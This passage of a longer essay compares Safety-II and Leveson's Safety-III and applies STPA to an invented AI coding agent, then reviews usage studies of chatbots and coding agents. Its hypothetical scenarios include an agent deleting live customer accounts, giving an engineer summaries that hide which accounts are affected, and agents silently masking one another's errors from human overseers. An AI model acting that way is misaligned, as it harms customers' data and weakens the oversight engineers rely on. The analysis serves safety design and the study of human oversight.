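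A few studies measured more concrete outcomes. A British acute medical unit chose a "save of the month", worked out why that case had gone well, and tried to make those factors more reliable. The unit's rate of cardiac arrests more than halved. On a children's intensive care unit, staff who prescribed antibiotics especially well received a written report of what they had achieved and why it mattered, and the unit's use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 percent. Birkeli and colleagues rate both studies as high in quality, but the falls could still have had other causes, such as the extra attention any improvement project brings. Both projects also focused on excellent performance, whereas Hollnagel is mostly interested in ordinary performance.

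Studying unremarkable work proved harder. Staff at a Swedish neonatal unit spent five to ten minutes each afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. Most comparisons of the unit's safety culture before and after showed no difference. Staff struggled to learn from situations they had already resolved because they took their own solutions for granted.

The Dutch wards should have provided a stronger test. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start using a method at different times, in random order, so that researchers can compare those that have started with those still waiting. The Covid-19 pandemic made this design impossible, and the researchers did not measure whether the method affected safety. Eight of the nine wards proposed or made improvements, such as reminding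 physicians to start the discharge at least four hours before the patient leaves. Only one ward wrote its changes into an action plan, and nobody checked later whether the wards had made the changes they proposed.

### Cooper's critique

The harshest criticism of this record comes from the safety consultant Dominic Cooper. In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), he groups Safety-II with several related movements as the "New View" and calls their main principles untested propositions. He found no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries, and no new practical method apart from FRAM. He also denies that the difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done was a discovery, because engineers and psychologists had used task analysis to study it since the 1960s. Hollnagel would probably accept this last point, as he traced the idea to the 1950s himself.

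Cooper also uses the argument from proportions against Hollnagel. If 99.9 percent of 125 million American workers stayed safe, 125,000 could still die at work in a year. The actual number in 2019 was 5,333, and he credits attention to what goes wrong for much of the difference. The calculation is a good warning to managers who find 99.9 percent reassuring, but it does not refute Hollnagel. He wants to study successes to have more of them, and he tells organisations to stay alert to failure as they do so.

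Cooper's evidence from Australian construction is more damaging to Hollnagel's case. Firms there have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to record what they do to manage safety, but researchers have seldom found a reliable link between these indicators and injuries. Measuring good practice is therefore a poor substitute for measuring harm. A developer that reported only how often its AI assistant completed tasks successfully would have the same problem.

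Other parts of Cooper's critique don't apply to Hollnagel. The call for "safety anarchists" that Cooper attacks at length came from Sidney Dekker, another writer in the group. Cooper also compares fishing captains who make every decision alone with fleets that have formal safety rules, where the rate of fatal accidents was half as high. That is an argument against leaving workers without constraints, but Hollnagel wants managers to understand variation and keep it within limits.

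Hollnagel seems not to have published a direct reply. The closest to one came from Mark Sujan, who co-wrote *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022). At a webinar described in Q Community's *Turning Safety-II thinking into action*, he presented Safety-I and Safety-II as compatible. This answers the charge that Safety-II would discard methods that work, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

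A fairer defence is that the older approach also has a weak record, at least in health care. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, observe that few evaluations of learning from errors show convincing reductions in harm, despite major investment. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, think the field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and they want researchers to make work their central subject instead of accidents. This doesn't show that Safety-II is effective, but it does mean that a hospital choosing between the approaches has little good evidence for either.

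Leistikow and Bal (2020) also point out that regulators and hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as going right. The same problem arises for an AI system when a user is satisfied with a wrong answer. Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

### Software teams and AI agents

AI systems are software, and teams that run large software services already have a strong tradition of investigating incidents. But Hochstein knows of no reliability team at any technology company that studies what its engineers do when nothing seems to be happening. Engineers tend to assume that a system stays up by itself until somebody breaks it, so they usually see everyday work as a threat to reliability rather than its source. Teams also have limited attention, and will focus it elsewhere when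 their monitoring screens are all green. Even others who share Hochstein's enthusiasm for these ideas mostly use them to investigate incidents better.

Software work is also hard to observe. An engineer sits alone at a computer rather than moving around a ward as a nurse does, and the messages colleagues exchange show only part of the work. Hochstein thinks interviews are the best way to study it, but he has no public examples of a company that has used them and become more reliable. Work done with AI assistants is somewhat easier to observe because the conversations leave a written record, though that record will omit corrections made elsewhere, such as when a colleague reads the finished report on paper and quietly fixes it.

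David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, the field from which Safety-II grew, applies related ideas to AI. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), he asks how to design AI agents that remain good partners to people and other software when something disrupts their shared work. He worries about automation that is "strong and wrong", a phrase from his earlier work with Dekker. Such a system has the authority to act and does what would be right if its model of the world were accurate, but the world has changed. Greater capability makes this more dangerous because the system's mistakes have larger effects.

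Woods draws on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which traced how automation both helped and hindered the crews. Automated systems sometimes hid each other's faults, or compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that made recovery even harder for the crew. The crews were central to resolving these problems. They changed which automation was doing what, often with poor information about what it would do next. A similar problem could arise in offices that use several AI agents, because an agent that silently repairs another's errors will make the whole system seem to work well until it can no longer keep up.

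He therefore recommends testing how people and agents work together. Testers would interrupt joint work already under way, then see how well the people and agents coordinated and whether they could resume afterwards. In the research Woods summarises, whether AI help was useful or harmful depended on how difficult the problem was, and having the AI explain itself did not improve joint performance.

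The slides give no figures for these results. The aviation evidence comes from flights on which something had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how often crews and automation handled similar disturbances without trouble. Woods's proposed tests are still evaluations, in which a tester chooses the disruptions. Studying ordinary work could help the tester choose them by showing which disruptions people and their AI agents already handle, and who handles them.

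## Leveson's objection and her alternative, hazard analysis

In 2006 Nancy Leveson, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods published a book on resilience engineering. By 2020 Leveson was calling Safety-II "a giant step backward". She set out her objections that year in a long paper that draws on 40 years in safety engineering, and returned to them in a later, shorter paper on health care. She fears that Safety-II will take money and attention away from methods that already prevent accidents. Hollnagel does not seem to have answered either paper in print, so the fairest test of her criticisms is to compare them with what he had already written.

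### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man, a description of her profession that misrepresents it to make it easy to attack. Hollnagel calls Safety-I reactive, meaning that people respond when something has happened or when they have classed a risk as unacceptable. Leveson replies that engineers have looked for hazards in advance for at least a hundred years, and that hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak.

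Hollnagel's own texts show that he knew engineers looked ahead. Hollnagel and colleagues include identifying hazards, in order to eliminate or contain them, in Safety-I. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, lists eliminating hazards by design as part of established practice, yet still calls that practice mainly reactive. Leveson is right to object to this misleading label. The white paper also classes her own accident model with Safety-I, on the grounds that its users reason backwards from consequences to causes. The model fits poorly there because she rejects the idea of a root cause. She also agrees with Hollnagel that safety emerges from the interactions between a system's parts, so nobody can establish it by examining the parts one at a time.

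But parts of Leveson's account support Hollnagel. In her expanded version of his table, standard safety engineers explain accidents as linear chains of failures that begin with a root cause, which is close to his description of Safety-I. She also accepts that much of the effort in health care has gone into investigating events afterwards, with techniques that are not very sophisticated. Hollnagel's description therefore suits the hospitals for which he wrote the white paper better than it suits aircraft manufacturers. Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the term Safety-I.

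### More success and more pollution

Leveson objects most strongly to the phrase "going right". An almost unlimited number of things can go right in a hospital or factory, and most of them have nothing to do with safety. In her example, a chemical plant meets its daily production quota while toxic chemicals pollute the land around it. Production and pollution can rise together, so more success does not necessarily mean fewer losses. A manager who cuts staff to raise profits could even make a plant more dangerous, although higher profits count as something going right.

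Hollnagel's definition is less empty than this suggests, because it counts only acceptable outcomes, and poisoning the neighbours is not acceptable. But someone must first decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and the result would look much like the list of losses Leveson starts with. Haavik reports a similar criticism from other writers, who say that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once its supporters define the boundaries of success. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, also find Safety-II's definition of success inherently vague.

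The white paper makes this problem worse by claiming that more acceptable outcomes mean a higher level of safety, and that organisations can therefore demonstrate improvement. An AI agent might go from completing 900 of every 1,000 tasks to completing 980 because its developer now lets it change live data without asking. The count of completed tasks would improve, but the customers' data would be in more danger.

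Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. When someone fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, the gun is reliable and firing it is safe. In a crowded shopping mall the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is no longer safe. She directs this argument mainly at the theory of high-reliability organisations, another school of safety research. It is a weaker objection to Hollnagel, whose definition of safety already refers to varying conditions. The distinction applies well to AI agents. A command that deletes 10,000 rows works as reliably on a live database as on a test copy, so a tester who checks only that the agent writes correct commands would give the agent the same score in both cases.

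### What people learn from success

People who go a long time without an accident often believe the risk has fallen. According to Leveson, only their perception has changed, and their overconfidence may lead them to take less care. Similarly, people who skip a step in a procedure without ill effect come to think it unnecessary. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how they worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose.

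Hollnagel and colleagues similarly warn organisations to guard against confirmation bias, so they do not recommend studying success as a source of reassurance. Leveson goes further, saying that people learn only from failure, or at least learn most from it. She cannot imagine why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know why pilots normally fly safely and brakes normally stop a car.

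One of Leveson's own cases suggests otherwise. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered. This type of surgery was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug at the handover because they had never needed to, and the electronic health record did not specify who should give it. The hospital had three such incidents before investigators used Leveson's methods to find the causes. To explain the omission, they had to learn what the nurse usually did and why it had usually worked, which is what Hollnagel recommends.

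Leveson also accepts the results of carefully controlled drug studies, which use uneventful cases as evidence by counting the patients who did well along with those who did not.

### Hollnagel's earlier answer

Twelve years before Leveson's first paper on Safety-II, Hollnagel argued that organisations need both "safety by design" and "safety by management". He accepts that engineers must design technology to be safe in advance, but argues that they can take every precaution only if they can describe the whole system. For that, they must know how the system works, the description must not contain too many details, they must be able to produce it fairly quickly, and the system must not change while they do so. Hollnagel calls a system that fails these conditions intractable. The people who work in it have to fill the gaps in the design by adjusting how they work, so managers must watch for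 combinations of adjustments that could do harm.

AI models are technology, so Hollnagel's argument implies that engineers should make them safe by design. But they don't meet at least two of his conditions for this, because researchers only partly understand how a model arrives at its output, and developers frequently replace one model with another.

Hollnagel concludes that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining how people work. Leveson considers this an overgeneralisation. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, but a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to shut out his captain before crashing the plane. She still thinks locking the door is right, because attackers are the more likely danger, and crews now have codes that override the lock. Developers make a similar choice when they deny an AI agent permission to delete data. The restriction will sometimes block legitimate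 work but may still be worthwhile.

Supporters of Safety-II had also heard the objection that engineers already do all this. Safety Differently's *What Safety-II isn't* responds that people who say this are often doing something useful that is not really consistent with Safety-II. This is a fair defence of Hollnagel's interviews and observations, but it does not answer Leveson's complaint that he presents anticipating hazards as a new feature of Safety-II.

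Hollnagel recommends Safety-II partly because the world has become too complex for older methods. A host of the podcast The Safety of Work also objects that if the world is too complex to understand, any new method will have the same problem. Leveson recommends her own tools for a similar reason, so the objection applies to her as well.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III, although she says it is not new. It extends System Safety, which American aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s. The title of patientsikkerhed.dk's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel* reflects this history. Engineers who follow Safety-III list the possible losses, then try to eliminate or control the hazards that could cause them.

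Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control of hazards. In her model, STAMP, a controller may be a person, software or an organisation. It gives instructions to whatever it controls, receives feedback on the results, and decides what to do next based on its picture of the current situation. An accident can happen because that picture is wrong, even if every component works as designed. In Leveson's hospital case, no equipment was broken, but the staff had no instruction about the new type of surgery and no feedback to show that nobody had given the drug.

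Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that people must be able to adapt when something unexpected happens, but she argues that designers have to make this possible. People need to be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to act, and intervene. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, which left them without working instruments or adequate means of controlling the reactors.

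### STPA applied to a coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding inadequate control before it causes a loss. An analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI coding agent to maintain its software. The agent can change the live database of customers and orders, but an engineer must approve each change first. A manager asks the agent to speed up the website by clearing out inactive accounts.

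The analyst begins with the losses that the shop and its customers want to avoid, such as permanently losing order records or exposing private details. One hazard is that the database is missing records that nobody can restore. Another is that people without permission can read private records. The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint, such as a rule that the agent may delete only records the shop can restore.

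Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The manager sets the engineer's rules and workload. The engineer approves, rejects or halts the agent's changes. The agent sends commands to the database and receives the results, then writes a summary for the engineer. The drawing already shows a weakness, in that the engineer's only feedback comes from the agent she is supposed to control.

The analyst then considers each control action in the drawing and asks whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways:

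| Type of unsafe control action | Agent changes the database | Engineer approves a change |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A command fails halfway, and the agent does not restore the records it has already altered | The engineer does not approve an urgent change that would stop a leak of private records |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The agent deletes live accounts because it has mistaken the database for a test copy | The engineer approves a deletion that includes accounts still in use |
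| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes an old table before copying its contents | The engineer approves a two-day-old list of inactive accounts, though some customers have since returned |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops copying records before the last batch | The engineer approves all changes for one task and leaves the approval in force for the next |

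Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action. Suppose the engineer approves a deletion that includes accounts still in use. The agent counts an account as inactive if nobody has logged in for a year, but some customers never log in because their subscriptions renew automatically. The agent's summary lists 40,000 inactive accounts, which is correct by its definition. The engineer has approved 300 changes without trouble and has 60 more to review that day. Her approval screen does not show individual accounts. She believes the shop can restore anything from last night's backup, but the backups have been failing for a week.

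Only the backup system malfunctioned. The agent tried to do what the manager asked, and the engineer followed the procedure. A tester who checked only whether the model would knowingly destroy customer data might have found nothing wrong.

Leveson's first priority is to eliminate the hazard. Hospitals, for example, can use tubes for medicine, oxygen and nutrition that do not fit one another. If elimination is impossible or too expensive, the designer tries to make the hazard rarer and to limit the harm it causes. The shop could let the agent mark accounts as closed but not delete them. If the shop must delete records, the approval screen could show the engineer a random sample of the affected accounts, taken directly from the database. The shop could also practise restoring its backups.

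In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the machine-learning industry about STPA and an older technique that lists the ways each component could fail. The interviews suggested that these methods could help people assess social and ethical risks in a more structured way, but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they applied both methods to real text-to-image products and found hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams, which a test of one model in isolation could easily miss. Neither study measured whether the analysis prevented harm.

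### The evidence, and the place of risk

The best figures in Leveson's favour come from SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE concentrates on a single hazard, the inability to control flooding and recover from it. Before the programme, according to Leveson, the United States lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. In the next 57 years it lost none in the programme, whereas the earlier rate would have meant 19 or more losses. Submarines and their crews also changed in many other ways, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement. The Navy started SUBSAFE long before STPA existed, so its record supports controlling hazards in general rather than Leveson's particular method.

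Leveson's evidence from health care is much weaker. She cites about two dozen applications of her approach and calls them very promising, but many are student theses or workshop presentations, and she gives no figures for how much harm they prevented. Based on results, hospitals therefore have little more reason to choose Safety-III than Safety-II.

Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, argues that the literature on all three approaches pays too little attention to risk. He thinks people need the concepts and methods of risk analysis to decide which approach is suitable and to apply it. The online shop's analyst, for example, has found eight unsafe control actions, and the shop probably cannot deal with all of them at once. To set priorities, it needs some idea of how likely each one is and how much harm it could cause, but STPA does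 not provide this.

Leveson distrusts numerical estimates of risk because new systems may have no relevant history, and because analysts often assume that failures are random and independent when they are not. Her caution makes sense when the shop first installs the agent. After three months, though, the shop will be able to tell from its records how often engineers approve out-of-date lists, and it would be foolish to ignore that number.

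### Checking the assumptions behind a design

Leveson does not think that engineers can stop once they have a safe design. Operators and regulators also have to watch the system in use, she says, to check that the assumptions behind the design still hold and that gradual changes are not increasing the danger. Leveson credits extensive operating data with an important role in making aviation and nuclear power safer. This is a substantial concession to anyone who wants to study ordinary work. For the online shop, the checks might look like this:

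| Assumption | Evidence from everyday records |
|---|---|
| The engineer examines each change before approving it | Time spent on each request, and whether it is falling |
| The agent makes only approved changes | Whether each entry in the database's own log matches an approval |
| The agent's summaries are accurate | A random sample of summaries, compared with the records that changed |
| The shop can restore deleted records | Results of regular trial restorations |

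All of these checks can reveal a problem before an accident happens. If the engineer's average review time falls from four minutes to six seconds, the shop should worry even if every change so far has been harmless.

Ale and colleagues explain that a deviation is unlikely to recur often if it causes an accident, but tends to persist if it causes no visible trouble. The persistent kind may affect only a second or third line of defence, which seems unimportant as long as the first one works. The shop's failed backups, for example, will cause no trouble until someone needs to restore a record.

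### Where Hollnagel and Leveson part

Their clearest disagreement is about whether uneventful work is evidence of safety. Hollnagel and his co-authors treat a growing number of acceptable outcomes as a sign of greater safety. Leveson denies that this follows, and the example of the shop supports her. After a thousand approvals without a loss, a count of outcomes would be the same whether the engineer read the requests carefully or clicked "approve" without looking. But the approval records can show how long she spent on them. Records of uneventful work can therefore provide good evidence about whether a control is operating, even when the lack of accidents provides very little.

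They also disagree about how far a design may rely on people to adapt. Hollnagel thinks people will always have to make up for gaps in the design, and regards their ability to do so as a resource. Leveson calls waiting until a system is in operation and then expecting people to deal with its hazards "the most dangerous approach". Lorin Hochstein concludes on his blog, Surfing Complexity, that relying on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable, so organisations should reduce the need for it and also build the expertise it requires.

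Hochstein's compromise leaves open how much of the danger designers can remove in advance. A reader of his post traces the dispute to Leveson's statement that engineers can usually predict the emergent behaviour of the systems they design. That claim is reasonable for a braking system but much less convincing for a language model, whose developers regularly discover abilities and habits they did not plan. The less predictable the model is, the more a company will depend on people noticing problems in use, and the more it needs Leveson's conditions to ensure that they can notice and intervene.

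Hollnagel and Leveson would also look for different things in everyday records. He would choose events by how often they occur and ask how people usually get the work done. She would start from the hazards and look for signs that a safety constraint or a design assumption no longer holds. Suppose the shop's engineers have stopped trusting the backups, so they copy customer records to their own laptops before approving a deletion, and this has saved the shop's data twice. An analyst using Leveson's method might never look for those copies, because no one designed the practice and it does not appear in the control structure. An analyst using Hollnagel's method could learn about it by asking the engineers how they cope with risky deletions, but might well record it as a sensible adjustment that keeps the work going. Checking the habit against Leveson's list of losses would reveal that it has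 also put private customer details on unprotected laptops.

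## How real use differs from the tasks in tests

An analyst could learn about habits like copying records to laptops from interviews or from logs of ordinary work. AI developers already hold many such logs, because chatbots store conversations and coding agents log the commands they run. Usage studies analyse these logs. Users discuss illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products in them, so developers avoid having people read them, and most of the studies use a model instead.

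### How a model reads the logs

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works. A researcher writes a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a name and short description for each cluster. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see the descriptions and counts but never the conversations themselves.

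Anthropic contrasts clustering usage data with evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers have to know beforehand what they are looking for. Clustering can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about, but only if they are fairly common. If only three customers use a model for something dangerous, their cluster will be too small to appear. Usage studies are therefore least useful for finding rare, severe misuse, which is what failure-focused testing does best.

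The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude will find an attitude in every conversation, and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even when nothing went wrong. Cluster descriptions also tend to be alarming, partly because the instructions encourage Claude to name harms plainly. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how common a harm is with multiple-choice questions that include a "nothing notable" option, rather than with open-ended clusters.

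Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can check the conversations. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's users. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. This is also a reason to be cautious about the frequencies that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues took from WildChat to weight their benchmark scores.

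### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used similar automated methods to classify a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, searches for information and help with writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, while programming accounted for only about 4 percent of messages. The study left out business accounts and companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products, and ChatGPT has since gained hundreds of millions of users.

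The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that the mix of uses changes substantially from day to day. Anthropic (2026) published it in June, after it began sampling conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time. Personal conversations rose from about 35 percent of chats on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These are changes in *p(s)*, the share of each type of case in the formula for the overall rate of misbehaviour. A tester who reweighted results with shares from May would give tax questions far too little weight for mid-April.

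A conversation's topic alone doesn't show how much depends on the answer. One of the outside groups, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, examined about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic reports that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users generally adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. The sample contained no business accounts, and Claude itself judged which tasks were consequential.

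People also bring AI systems tasks so easy that few testers would include them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants, in which people were offered a chatbot for small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. They used it for 47 percent of the tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33 percent. On five of the simplest tasks, between 21 and 54 percent of people used it, though about 2 percent of the separate group expected to. People also expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved less than 8.

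These results are a reason to study logs as well as conduct the kind of interviews Hollnagel recommends, since people may not know how often they use AI or what they gain from it. They are also a reason to be cautious about the survey in the June edition of the Economic Index, in which 86 percent of roughly 9,700 Claude users reported working faster. But the experiments used tasks that take less than five minutes, and the benefits may be much clearer on a task that takes a day.

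The requests people make most often aren't necessarily the ones that matter most in their jobs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up about a third of them, and nearly half of the sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. A benchmark that copied this mix of sessions would represent the work scientists currently give Claude, which may not be the work where a mistake would most damage their research.

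### What agents do

Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so a study of their use has to look at those actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the actions into sessions. The second is Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. One analysis used 500,000 of these sessions.

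Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. The share of agents that write software may be smaller, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times while another kind of agent finishes its job in three actions. Claude classified only 0.8 percent of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and detected some sign of human involvement in 73 percent. The 73 percent figure could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, or too low, because customers may review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

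The riskiest cluster consisted of attempts to create ordinary-looking software with hidden code that steals access keys. Anthropic suspects many of the riskiest actions came from customers running security tests. Deployment records therefore include evaluations, and someone who sees only a single tool call cannot reliably tell them from real attacks.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. This increase was smooth across model releases, so it probably also reflected more ambitious or trusting users and improvements to the product. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had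 doubled by mid-February, so newcomers with different habits may have caused the decline.

Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. A test with a fixed rule for approvals cannot represent both new and experienced users.

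The comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to automate their work from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The approval figures also describe an older version of Claude Code, which asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August, in which a classifier runs alongside the agent's tool calls. For people on those plans, automatic approval no longer shows that they chose to trust the agent.

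### Who makes the decisions, and who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines whether users or the agent made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. The agent made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

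In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions. With that many actions per session, even a small share of irreversible actions can affect a large share of sessions. If 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible and occurred independently, a session of 40 actions would have a 1 − 0.992^40, or about 27 percent, chance of containing at least one. This is not an estimate for Claude Code, because the calculation combines figures from two different sources and irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs.

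Claude also rated how well each user understood the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules her accounting script must follow. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

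| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The first two rows cover all sessions with a clear goal, and the last covers only those that ran into trouble. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be nearly as useful as mastery. The user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

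Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, which rules out some other explanations. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Verified success also depends on whether users leave evidence of it. Managers had the highest rate of any occupation, possibly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

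### What happens after the session

None of these studies follows the work after the user's session ends. A session could end with passing tests and code that nobody uses. Data from employers can show some of what happens later. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A usage study might count a change as a success when the programmer saved it, even if a colleague then spent an afternoon correcting it.

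Reviewing agents' work is also a problem at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so these figures are better evidence of what may happen elsewhere than of what is common now.

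### Complete tasks, no help and a clear end

A typical test of an agent gives it a complete task and leaves it alone until it submits an answer that the tester can score. This makes models easy to compare, because each receives the same instructions and no model benefits from a more helpful user. Anthropic's two coding studies show how often ordinary sessions depart from this arrangement:

| What a typical test assumes | What happened in Claude Code |
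|---|---|
| The task is complete | 13% of Claude's own stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access |
| Nobody helps | 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections |
| The task has a clear end | 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, and 5% changed the requirements |

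About 8 percent of the sessions in the June study had no clear goal. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A model that guessed which approach the user wanted might score better on a test that rewards finishing, though many users would prefer to be asked.

A model may do worse in real use than in tests because people leave out information that a tester would have supplied. It may also do better, because people notice when it has misunderstood and correct it. Novices and experts using the same product give the model different amounts of this help, so a single success rate would describe neither group very well.

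How people use AI also depends on the product. In the Economic Index, half of the chat-based conversations that led to a blog post or article involved at least 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt, even though the requests were similar. Claude Code users tend to choose more capable models, but they delegated more even when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This comparison is a real counterpart to the two hypothetical clinical systems that Vishwarupe and colleagues described.

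### Five-hour tasks and 45-second turns

Comparing test results with usage data may suggest that people use only a fraction of what agents can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50 percent success rate. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes when Anthropic made the comparison.

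METR's and Anthropic's figures measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long the task takes a human expert. This measures the task's difficulty, so an agent that finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes still gets credit for five hours. METR notes that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an everyday job, because the people it timed knew less of the task's background. Anthropic measured how long the agent ran, and stopped timing whenever it asked a question. A faster model could therefore have shorter turns and a longer time horizon, and a difficult job could consist of twenty short turns.

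Anthropic says the figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for that, and data from the company's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, so the data shows that staff could safely intervene less as the tool got better. It doesn't show whether they had been intervening too much before.

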